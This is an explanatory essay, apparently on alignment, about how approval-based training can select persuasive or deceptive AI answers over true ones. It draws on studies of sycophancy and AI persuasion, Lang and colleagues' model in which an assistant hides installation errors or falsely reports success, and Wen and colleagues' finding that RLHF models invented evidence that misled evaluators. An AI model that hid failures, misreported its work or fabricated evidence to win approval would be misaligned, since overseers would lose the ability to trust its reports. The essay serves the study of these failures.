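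The reader calculates correctly. They know that half the confident answers are wrong, and they approve at the threshold they set. But the system's tone doesn't help them. They correctly approve 30% of answers and correctly reject another 40%, so 70% of their verdicts are right, the same as if they had rejected everything. An honest tone would have made every verdict right. A stricter reader loses less accuracy. If the threshold is 75%, the system can sound confident on only a seventh of its wrong answers and still win approval, and the share of answers approved falls to 40%.

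The gain comes from the threshold. The reader's belief ends at 50% in six cases out of ten and at zero in the other four, so its average is $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0=0.3$, the same as before. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule places no other limit on persuasion, so beliefs can spread out in any pattern whose average equals the prior. Raising some beliefs from 30% to 50% wins approval, while lowering the rest to zero loses none, because the reader would not have approved at 30%. If the rating equalled the reader's belief, the rises and falls would cancel and the average rating would stay at 30% under any policy.

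Other ways of turning belief into ratings reward other policies. The table gives the average rating in the same example, where $b$ is the reader's belief that an answer is right.

| Rating | Tone reveals nothing | Confident on 3/7 of wrong answers | Confident only when right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if $b\geq0.5$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| $b$ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $b^2$ | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
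| $\sqrt{b}$ | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Suppose an evaluator's rating depends on $b$, their probability that the answer is right. If they rate by $b^2$, they give high marks only to answers they are nearly sure of, and the system does best by revealing everything it knows. If they rate by $\sqrt{b}$, even an answer that might be right gets a fairly high mark, and the system does best by revealing nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that full disclosure is best in general when the payoff curves upwards with belief, and no disclosure when it curves downwards. Whether honesty improves the system's ratings therefore depends on how approval changes with belief.

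Kamenica and Gentzkow's result assumes that the persuader commits to a policy in advance and that the audience knows it. A language model with frozen weights meets the first condition fairly well. The second is less realistic, since few readers know how often a chatbot sounds confident when it is wrong. For rational readers the 60% is a maximum, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication would gain the persuader more. This limit does not apply to misinformed readers. A system that always sounded confident would win approval every time from a reader who believed it followed the 3/7 policy. The theory does not explain how a system would arrive at a profitable policy. However, *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses the theory to build games in which one language model learns to persuade another.

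People also depart from Bayes' rule in ways that can help or hinder a persuader. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects several mathematical descriptions of these departures. In conservative updating, people move only part of the way from their prior to the Bayesian posterior. A reader who moves four-fifths of the way would be only 46% sure that a confident answer was right under the 3/7 policy, and would not approve it. The system would have to sound confident on fewer of its wrong answers, and could win at most 55% approval. In base-rate neglect, people give too little weight to their prior. If the reader took the square root of the prior odds before updating, the system could sound confident on 65% of its wrong answers and win 76% approval.

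Looking up the facts may not be enough to protect a reader from this, as Wojtowicz (2024) explains in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*. He considers a speaker with a stock of true facts who wants to find a selection that raises a listener's belief above some level. Checking a proposed selection is easy, but finding one can be very hard, because each fact may change the significance of the others, and 30 facts already allow about a billion selections. He proves that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that a method that solved every case quickly would also give quick solutions to a large class of famously difficult problems. A listener may therefore accept a case that they would never have assembled themselves, even if every fact in it is public. The result concerns the worst case, and some selections are easy to find, as in the model of Chandra and colleagues. Wojtowicz also assumes a naive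 listener, who updates on the facts they hear without asking why the speaker left out the rest.

### An experiment with number sequences

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) study a slightly different chatbot, which picks examples that would be typical if the reader's stated view were true. They prove that a reader who treats these examples as independent evidence makes no progress toward the truth on average.

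The 3/5 and 2/5 likelihoods illustrate the proof. A reader who is 60% sure of a view voices it 60% of the time. The chatbot then gives an example supporting that view with probability 3/5 if the reader voiced it, and 2/5 if they voiced the opposite. The reader therefore sees support $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=52\%$ of the time, which raises their confidence to 69%. The other 48% of the time, their confidence drops to 50%, so the average is still 60%. As the examples accumulate, individual readers become more certain, but the group gets no closer to the truth.

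Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds they stated a guess, rated their confidence in it, and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. For some participants, the chatbot was told to confirm the guess, so someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12. For others, it was told to contradict the guess while keeping to the true rule, for example with 2-8-14. A third version used a prepared list of random even numbers, a fourth was told to validate the participant enthusiastically, and a fifth had no special instructions about which sequences to give.

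Among people who received random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the ordinary chatbot and 8.4% of those who used the confirming one. Yet confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale with the ordinary chatbot and by 9.5 with the confirming one, while it fell by 56.8 among those who saw random sequences. Among participants whose guesses the chatbot contradicted, 14.1% found the rule and confidence fell by 20.6 points.

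The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could easily have arisen by chance, and the comparison between the ordinary chatbot and random sequences was not among the pre-registered tests. Dropout was also uneven, with 16% of people in the random condition giving no final confidence rating, against 2% in the confirming condition. But the 62-point gap in confidence between the ordinary chatbot and random sequences is too large for uneven dropout to explain.

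The ordinary chatbot affected people much as the confirming one did, even though it had not been told to flatter anyone. Batista and Griffiths suggest that approval training may be responsible, but they also consider that the model may have treated a stated guess as a request for supporting examples. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It supports the claim that the chatbot's behaviour affects people, but leaves open whether training selected the behaviour for that effect.

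### How far people can be persuaded

The largest recent effects come from conversations in which researchers instruct an AI to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament. In conversations about British policy, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about another topic. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

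The AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much it can say. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This matters for approval training, where a model can usually give an evaluator a long answer full of facts that nobody has time to check.

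Chatbots persuaded people far less during everyday use than in a conversation meant to persuade them. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. It shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

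Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds a similar gap outside research. In the 2026 American midterms, one campaign used chatbots to canvass by text message, and only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Tadepalli also observes that Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted, but this is weaker evidence because many other things affect an election. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that the laboratory advantage carries over to real-world settings, but warns that AI persuasion is unusually hard to measure.

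Inattention protects voters much better than it protects evaluators, because a voter can ignore a text message, while an evaluator has agreed to read the answer and judge it. That puts evaluators closer to the laboratory participants. An answer can also earn a high rating without changing an evaluator's politics, as long as it leaves them thinking it is a good answer, often on a question about which they had no firm opinion beforehand.

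## Ratings that follow belief instead of fact

A user asks an AI assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on another customer's reservation. The user sees a confirmed table and gives a thumbs-up. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, uses this example to explain how training can reward behaviour that people would reject if they knew about it. The user wants a table and disapproves of hacking throughout, but gives a good rating because they mistakenly believe the assistant booked the table legitimately.

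*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this kind of mistake. The model describes assistants that carry out tasks, but a small change makes it fit systems that only answer questions.

### What happened and what the evaluator sees

Let $s$ be the full record of what happened while the assistant worked. The true return, $G(s)$, is how good that record is by the evaluator's own standards. An evaluator who saw everything would rate by $G$. In the model, however, the evaluator sees only an observation $o(s)$, such as a log file, and several different records may produce the same log. The evaluator forms a belief $B(s'\mid o)$, the probability that record $s'$ lies behind observation $o$, and rates the average value of the possible records, weighted by that belief. This is the observed return:

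$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

Standard RLHF treats the ratings as if the evaluator had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that if each record always produces the same observation, a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons will learn $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, apart from a constant that makes no difference to training. The evaluator wants the policy $\pi$ with the highest $J$, but training looks for the one with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$:

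$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[G(s)\big],\qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big].$$

$J$ is how well the policy does on average, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is how well it appears to do. The belief $B$ can be any set of probabilities, so the model covers gullible evaluators as well as careful ones. It assumes that evaluators correctly calculate the average value from their beliefs and choose between records accordingly, with some random error. This assumption is generous, and Lang and colleagues expect real evaluators to do no better.

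### An installation with hidden errors

In the main example, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator reads only the log. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA as well brings the total to 11, while a failed attempt brings it down to −4. The assistant can also add a short instruction to its command to discard error messages. The log then still shows a successful installation but not a failed one. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures more than open ones, so a hidden failure brings the total to $-4-h$, where $h$ is the extra penalty.

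Suppose the log shows that the drivers are in place and nothing about CUDA. Either the assistant stopped there, which is worth 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. If the evaluator suspects a hidden failure with probability $q$, the log earns

$$(1-q)\times 1+q\,(-4-h)=1-q(5+h).$$

An open failure earns −4, so hiding the error looks better whenever $q<5/(5+h)$, where $q$ is the evaluator's probability that a silent log conceals a failure and $h$ is the penalty. The assistant does better by showing its errors only if $q$ is above 83% when the penalty is 1, or above 50% when it is 5.

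The table gives the results for a penalty of 1 in two situations. In the first, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 50%. In the second, it installs successfully 10% of the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 90%.

| Policy after installing the drivers | $J$, first situation | $J_{\text{obs}}$, first situation | $J$, second situation | $J_{\text{obs}}$, second situation |
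|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first situation, the best policy is to try CUDA and show any errors, but training selects the policy that hides them. In the second, the assistant should stop, because CUDA will probably fail. But a suspicious evaluator thinks a log with no CUDA output probably hides an error, so training selects an assistant that no longer hides errors but probably wastes effort by trying CUDA where the evaluator can see it.

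Lang and colleagues simulated the example with evaluators whose beliefs they had set. The learned policy switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the point the formula predicts. This confirms the algebra but doesn't measure how suspicious real evaluators are.

### Inflated results and wasted effort

The two situations illustrate a general theorem. For each record, let $E^+$ be the amount by which the evaluator overestimates its value, and $E^-$ the amount by which the evaluator underestimates it. At least one of them is always zero. Averaging over everything a policy does gives

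$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi).$$

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy. It shows deceptive inflation if evaluators overestimate it more than the reference policy and it appears to do better. It shows overjustification if evaluators underestimate it less but it actually does worse. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could report last week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest on what to do next, but uses the whole hour to prove how much work they did.

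The theorem assumes that each record always produces the same observation. Let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$, and let $\pi^*$ be one that maximises $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$. Then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. The proof takes one line. Applying the equation above to both policies and subtracting gives

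$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}})-\bar E^+(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\bar E^-(\pi^*)-\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]=\big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}})-J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big].$$

Each policy scores higher than the other on its own measure, so both brackets on the right are positive, and at least one bracket on the left must be too. If the $\bar E^+$ bracket is positive, the policy shows deceptive inflation. If the $\bar E^-$ bracket is positive, it shows overjustification.

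The theorem assumes that training has picked a worse policy and describes what form the failure must take. It gives no reason to think that this will happen in a particular case, or that the loss will be large. It also concerns the policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, whereas real training stops earlier and penalises the policy for moving far from its starting point. Lang and colleagues' definition of "deceptive" requires only that evaluators overestimate the policy more and that it looks better, so the assistant need not know that it has an evaluator. The result therefore bears on the selection claim but leaves the planning claim open.

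A hidden log is not always a sign of this problem. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that when an assistant shares the human's goals and both may see only part of what is going on, the assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human sees to serve those goals best. To attribute interference to approval training, a researcher would have to show that it raised the ratings and lowered the true return.

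### When the answer is all the evaluator sees

In Lang and colleagues' model, the evaluator's observations depend on the state of the world and not directly on the assistant's actions. The assistant can suppress an error message, but it cannot print a false message of success. Lang and colleagues deliberately exclude the case of an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing. But evaluators of a question-answering system normally have to rely on such assurances, since the system's own words are their main evidence.

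The mathematics can accommodate this if the record includes the answer. Let $w$ stand for the relevant facts, $x$ for the question and $y$ for the answer, and suppose that the evaluator sees only $x$ and $y$. Each record still produces a single observation, so the theorem still applies. The observed return becomes

$$G_{\text{obs}}(w,x,y)=\sum_{w'}B(w'\mid x,y)\,G(w',x,y).$$

The facts $w$ do not appear on the right-hand side, so the same answer to a question earns the highest rating whatever the truth is. In the installation example, the facts still had some influence, because only a real success could put a success message in the log. Here, a system could maximise its score without knowing anything about the subject, as long as it had learned during training what evaluators believe.

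Suppose the assistant reports on the installation in words and the evaluator has no log. An honest report of failure is rated −4. If the evaluator thinks a report of success is true with probability $t$ and hides a failure worth −5 otherwise, then a false report is rated $11t-5(1-t)=16t-5$, which is higher than −4 whenever $t$ is above 1/16. Even an evaluator who disbelieves nine out of ten reports of success would, on average, rate the false report above the honest one.

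Lang and colleagues also give their evaluator no memory or moods, so the same observation always leads to the same belief. Real evaluators may be less stable. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the standard method treats disagreement among evaluators as noise around a fixed preference, and the available data usually contain the question, the answers, the choice and perhaps the time. Such data would show a shift in the evaluators' state only indirectly.

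There is experimental evidence that evaluators' preferences can depend on beliefs they did not get from the answer. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short road is better only if the car can drive it safely, so a person's preference depends on how capable they think the car is. When the researchers primed participants to change their beliefs about an agent's abilities, the participants' preferences changed too. If a sentence from a researcher can do this, a system's earlier answers might as well. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, allow for this by including the user's beliefs, goals and feelings in a hidden state that changes during the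 interaction. That state could also include changes in what the evaluator wants, which is a different problem from a mistake about the facts.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

The gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ disappears if the evaluator knows which policy produced the record, understands how the world works and reasons by Bayes' rule. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluator knows that the assistant always hides errors. The evaluator then knows from a silent log that the installation failed, and rates it −5. The average rating is $0.5\times 11+0.5\times(-5)=3$, which is the true value. The honest policy, which shows errors, gets 3.5, so training would favour it.

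The same holds when the evaluator has only the assistant's word. If the assistant claims success every time, an evaluator who knows this learns nothing from the claim and gives every report 3 points. That is 8 too few for each success and 8 too many for each failure, and the errors cancel. They always cancel for an evaluator who reasons perfectly, because such an evaluator's beliefs, averaged over everything the policy might produce, match the actual frequencies. Lang and colleagues note that this evaluator could even rate the policy correctly without observing anything, by working out how well it does on average.

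They call these conditions unrealistic, and RLHF makes them harder to meet. The policy changes throughout training, so the evaluator's beliefs would have to change with it, but a fitted reward model still reflects the beliefs evaluators held when they made their comparisons. Evaluators also compare individual answers, and the errors cancel only on average. The result also requires ratings to equal expected value. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that when an audience approves above a threshold, a persuader can gain its approval even if it is fully informed.

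### When approval tracks the truth

A critic can reply that people usually approve of good answers because the answers are good, which is consistent with the model. If the evaluator sees enough to judge every record correctly, $G_{\text{obs}}$ equals $G$ and training optimizes the right quantity. If the evaluator misjudges everything by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the error does no harm. Uneven errors can also be harmless if they don't change which policy ranks first. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the best policy ranks first even though evaluators overestimate or underestimate it.

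Checking brings the facts back into the rating. Suppose the evaluator of the spoken report believes 90% of claims of success, but tests the installation in a fraction $c$ of cases before rating. After a failure, a false report earns $-4-h$ if the evaluator tests it. On average it earns

$$-4-h+0.9\,(1-c)(15+h).$$

An honest report earns −4. With a penalty of 1 for concealment, honesty is the better choice only if the evaluator tests more than 93% of the claims. With a penalty of 100, testing 3.4% is enough. Approval can therefore track truth when checking takes so little effort that evaluators nearly always do it, or when they check occasionally and severely punish any falsehood they discover. It is hard for evaluators to punish severely with a thumbs-down, because it looks the same for a clumsy sentence as for a lie.

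The objection is right about many questions, but it is weakest where the evaluator is not an expert. Dragan says she might prefer a convincing answer about neuroscience to a factual one, because she doesn't know the facts. Checks that look easy can also fail. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it had grasped the ball and rewarded it.

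### When the evaluator is a machine

Another objection is that in much of today's training, no person reads each answer. Which parts of the argument still apply depends on what produces the score.

If the score comes from a reward model fitted to people's choices, most of the argument still applies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* still describes this arrangement in 2026 as the standard form of RLHF. Lang and colleagues' theorem is about this procedure. The reward model learns their $G_{\text{obs}}$, so it contains whatever mistakes the evaluators' beliefs introduced, even if none of those evaluators reads the new answers.

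An AI grader is a language model that reads an answer and scores it, often following written instructions. It may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but the mathematics applies to any evaluator that scores as if it were estimating an unseen value from what it can see. A grader that cannot check a claim has to judge it by how it looks, much as a person does. Lang and Forré describe two experiments in which artificial evaluators failed in this way. In one, a language model altered a file without the evaluator's knowledge, so that an unfinished checklist appeared complete. In the other, the evaluator could not tell whether the learner had reached a good diamond or a bad ghost, and the learner came to approach the ghost.

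An AI grader's ratings can still diverge from the facts, but answers selected for high ratings will mislead people only if people and the grader make the same errors. That seems likely when developers have tuned the grader to agree with human ratings, and less likely when it rewards some oddity that no person would care about.

Automatic checkers, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, are the hardest case for the argument. An answer cannot persuade a program that compares a final number with the known solution. If the check is exact and covers everything that matters, $G_{\text{obs}}$ equals $G$, and the argument does not apply to that part of training. Usually the check covers less. A program may confirm the final number but not check the explanation, or run tests that miss a security hole. The system can then score well with a bad result because the test is flawed, regardless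 of what anyone believes. Belief matters again where a person's judgement affects the score. Dragan imagines a coding model that earns its reward whenever people deploy its code. The code passes its tests, but the people deciding whether to deploy it may not notice its subtler faults.

### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

If developers knew what an evaluator believed about each answer, they could interpret the ratings in light of those beliefs. For the robot hand, they would treat the high rating as approval of the successful grasp the evaluator thought they saw, and would not reward the hand for being in front of the ball.

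Lang and colleagues tried this in their simulated installations, where they knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. They searched for a return function that, averaged over those beliefs, would reproduce the evaluator's choices. In four settings where ordinary RLHF had chosen the wrong policy, the corrected method found the right one in three, though they attributed one of the three to luck. It failed in the first situation in the table above because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so the ratings reflect only an average of the two values. The evaluator's choices therefore fit the true return function no better than one that puts an enormous value on success with hidden errors and a correspondingly low value on ordinary success.

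Nobody can list a real person's probabilities for every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré work with features instead. In one of their examples, an evaluator reads blocks of code, and the features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator's rating is the sum of the features they think are present, each multiplied by how much they care about it.

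To see how the correction works, suppose an evaluator misses a vulnerability in a valid block and gives the block 3 points. A developer who knows what the evaluator noticed can conclude that validity is worth 3, but learns nothing about the value of a vulnerability. The rating would be consistent even with a preference for vulnerabilities. Now suppose the evaluator spots a vulnerability in a second valid block and gives that block −5. The developer can work out that a vulnerability counts for −8 and correct the first block's score from 3 to −5.

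The method can therefore tolerate mistakes, but it requires a lot of information. Someone has to know which features each block really has and which ones the evaluator thought it had. The evaluator also has to recognise every important feature at least some of the time, because ratings carry no information about a fault that nobody notices. Lang and colleagues prove that when the ratings leave no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. But more ratings will not remove that error. In Zolnouri and Cayci's analysis, more comparisons reduce the error from limited data, but the error from a faulty model of the hidden state remains.

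Lang and Forré relax the requirement for an exact model of the evaluator. A broader model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and the ratings still leave no ambiguity. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a large language model. One version would represent what is really in the code or the answer, and another would represent what the evaluator thinks is there. Developers might obtain the second by prompting the language model to think like a typical human evaluator, by fine-tuning it, or by using an earlier, less capable stage of its training. Lang and Forré have not tested the proposal and call this part of it speculative. Even if the language model imitates a person's mistakes in its output, it may still represent the truth internally.

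Developers could also try to correct evaluators' beliefs instead of modelling them. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much a trained policy can lose when evaluators misjudge an agent's abilities, and this limit rises with the size of the misjudgement. Their priming experiment suggests that briefing evaluators before they give ratings could reduce the misjudgement. But evaluators would not learn from a briefing about a system's general abilities whether a particular answer is true.

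Knowing the evaluator's values is not enough to score a question-answering system's new answer, because the score also depends on whether the answer is true. In Lang and Forré's proposal, the language model has to supply the truth, so it must represent the truth on questions the evaluator cannot settle. The version of the model that stands in for the evaluator must have the same gaps in knowledge as the evaluator.

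## How training selects answers by the reactions they get

When evaluators rate a false answer above a true one, training on their ratings makes the false answer more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate this increase for an idealised form of RLHF. Its size depends on the ratings, how often the system gave each answer before training, and how strongly the developers optimise for the ratings.

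### How ratings change the odds

Shapira and colleagues measure the strength of training by $\beta$, the inverse of the penalty weight $\tau$, so a larger $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The best policy under the RLHF objective is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by the weight $e^{\beta r}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. No other policy can do better, because the objective for any policy $\pi$ equals

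$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log Z(x)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta\big)\Big),$$

and the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when $\pi$ is $\pi_\beta$ and positive otherwise.

Take an invented example. A user asks about something on which they hold a common misconception. The starting model gives a true answer with probability 0.7, which evaluators rate 1, and a false but agreeable answer with probability 0.3, which they rate 2. At $\beta=1$ the weights are about 2.72 and 7.39, so the share of false answers becomes

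$$\frac{0.3\times 7.39}{0.7\times 2.72+0.3\times 7.39}=54\%.$$

At $\beta=2$ it becomes 76%.

Developers can get a similar result without changing the model. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N candidate answers and show the user the one with the highest predicted rating. In the example, the user sees the true answer only if all N candidates are true, so the share of false answers shown is $1-0.7^N$.

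| Strength of training | False share | Candidates drawn | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0$ | 30% | 1 | 30% |
| $\beta=1$ | 54% | 2 | 51% |
| $\beta=2$ | 76% | 4 | 76% |
| $\beta=3$ | 90% | 8 | 94% |

The exponential formula depends on the size of the gap between ratings, and doubling the gap has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Best-of-N uses only the order of the ratings, so the right-hand column would be the same even if evaluators rated the false answer 200.

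The gap of 1 means that evaluators choose the false answer 73% of the time, but a much weaker bias can have the same effect if training is stronger. If they chose it only 55% of the time, the gap would be 0.2, and the false share would reach 54% at $\beta=5$.

### Which traits grow

Most traits of an answer are less clear-cut than in this example, so Shapira and colleagues prove a general result. Let $g$ be 1 for answers that have some trait, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, and 0 for the rest. Training changes the share of answers with the trait by

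$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

A trait becomes more common exactly when answers with it have a higher average weight than answers without it. In the example, the covariance is 0.98 and $Z$ is 4.12. Dividing the covariance by $Z$ gives 0.24, the rise from 30% to 54%.

For best-of-N, the change is $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(g,U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the fraction of the starting model's answers that rate no higher than the given answer. This formula assumes that no two answers tie. The invented example has only two possible ratings, so answers do tie, and the table counts the cases directly instead.

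The starting model matters because training can only shift probability between answers that the model already gives. If the model gave the false answer 0.1% of the time, training at $\beta=2$ with the same ratings as before would raise that to about 0.7%. Approval training therefore has little to amplify in a model that rarely gives false answers, whatever the user believes.

Average ratings can also be a poor guide to what strong training will do. Suppose every true answer is rated 1, while nine in ten of the agreeable false answers are rated 0 and the tenth, which is brilliant flattery, is rated 4. The false answers average only 0.4, and weak training at $\beta=0.25$ reduces their share from 30% to 28%. At $\beta=1$ their share rises to 50%, because answers are weighted exponentially by rating and the weight of the brilliant flattery grows fastest. A developer who tested only a lightly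 trained version would conclude that training on these ratings makes false answers less common.

The theorem doesn't explain why a trait correlates with high ratings. If evaluators like long answers and a model's false answers are longer, training will make false answers more common even if no evaluator believes them. A rise in false answers therefore doesn't by itself show that training selected them for their effect on evaluators' beliefs.

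### Reward models that prefer agreement

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in ratings to the comparisons from which developers fit the reward model, specifically those between an answer that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the evaluators accurately, the average gap equals the average log-odds that they prefer the agreeing answer in these pairs. This average can be negative even if evaluators prefer agreement in most pairs. If they prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and weak training favours correction.

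Evaluators might prefer agreement because it seems kind, even if they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's mistake. Only the second reason involves a false belief about the subject, which the evaluator may have held before reading anything. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, since the rater then has all of the user's misconceptions.

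To find out how common the gap is, they took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

They then applied best-of-N to a model's own answers. Drawing more candidates increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. No people took part in these tests, though reward models of this kind are trained on people's choices. The results support the theory about the direction of change and also show that the same training makes a model more truthful on most of the questions tested.

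The theory suggests correcting this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers when the user is wrong. In the invented example, a penalty of 1 cancels the gap and returns the share of false answers to 30%. The corrected policy is the closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model. But to apply the penalty, developers must detect agreement reliably and know which users are wrong.

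### Whether reweighting is a search

The approval argument calls training a search over belief states. None of the formulas above contains a belief state, but one is easy to add. Suppose that each answer leaves the evaluator in some belief state $b$, and that the rating depends only on $b$. Adding up the probabilities of all the answers that lead to the same state gives

$$P_{\text{after}}(b)=\frac{P_{\text{before}}(b)\,e^{\beta r(b)}}{Z}.$$

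Training then reweights belief states exactly as it reweights answers. If ratings also depend on length or politeness, the weight on a belief state $b$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers that lead to $b$.

"Search" may still overstate what the procedure does. It multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, which favors some answers without seeking them out. Nothing in it represents a mind or works out how to change one. It also cannot find an answer that the starting model would never give, because a probability of zero stays zero whatever the weight.

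Real training does somewhat more than filter answers. The algorithm samples some answers, shifts the policy towards those with high ratings, and samples again, so an answer that was once rare can become common, and training can then sample variations on it. Sampling also limits what training can find. Suppose one answer in a million would earn a rating 15 points above all the others. At $\beta=1$ the formula gives it 77% of the final policy, but a developer who draws 100,000 answers from the starting model has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The formula describes the result of a search that could try every answer, while practical training tries only some of them. "Selection" is therefore the safer word, and it is enough for the argument.

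### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how such selection affects people who read the answers. In their question-answering task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained it with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of arguments in this task, and the other imitated the general preferences of users of ChatbotArena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They also trained a second model to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

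They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who could see the story and had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The last column covers only cases where both versions were wrong.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
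|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every setting, but the models' correctness barely changed. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but its inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical before and more convincing afterwards. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of its made-up statistics. The programs written after training were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed them all. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

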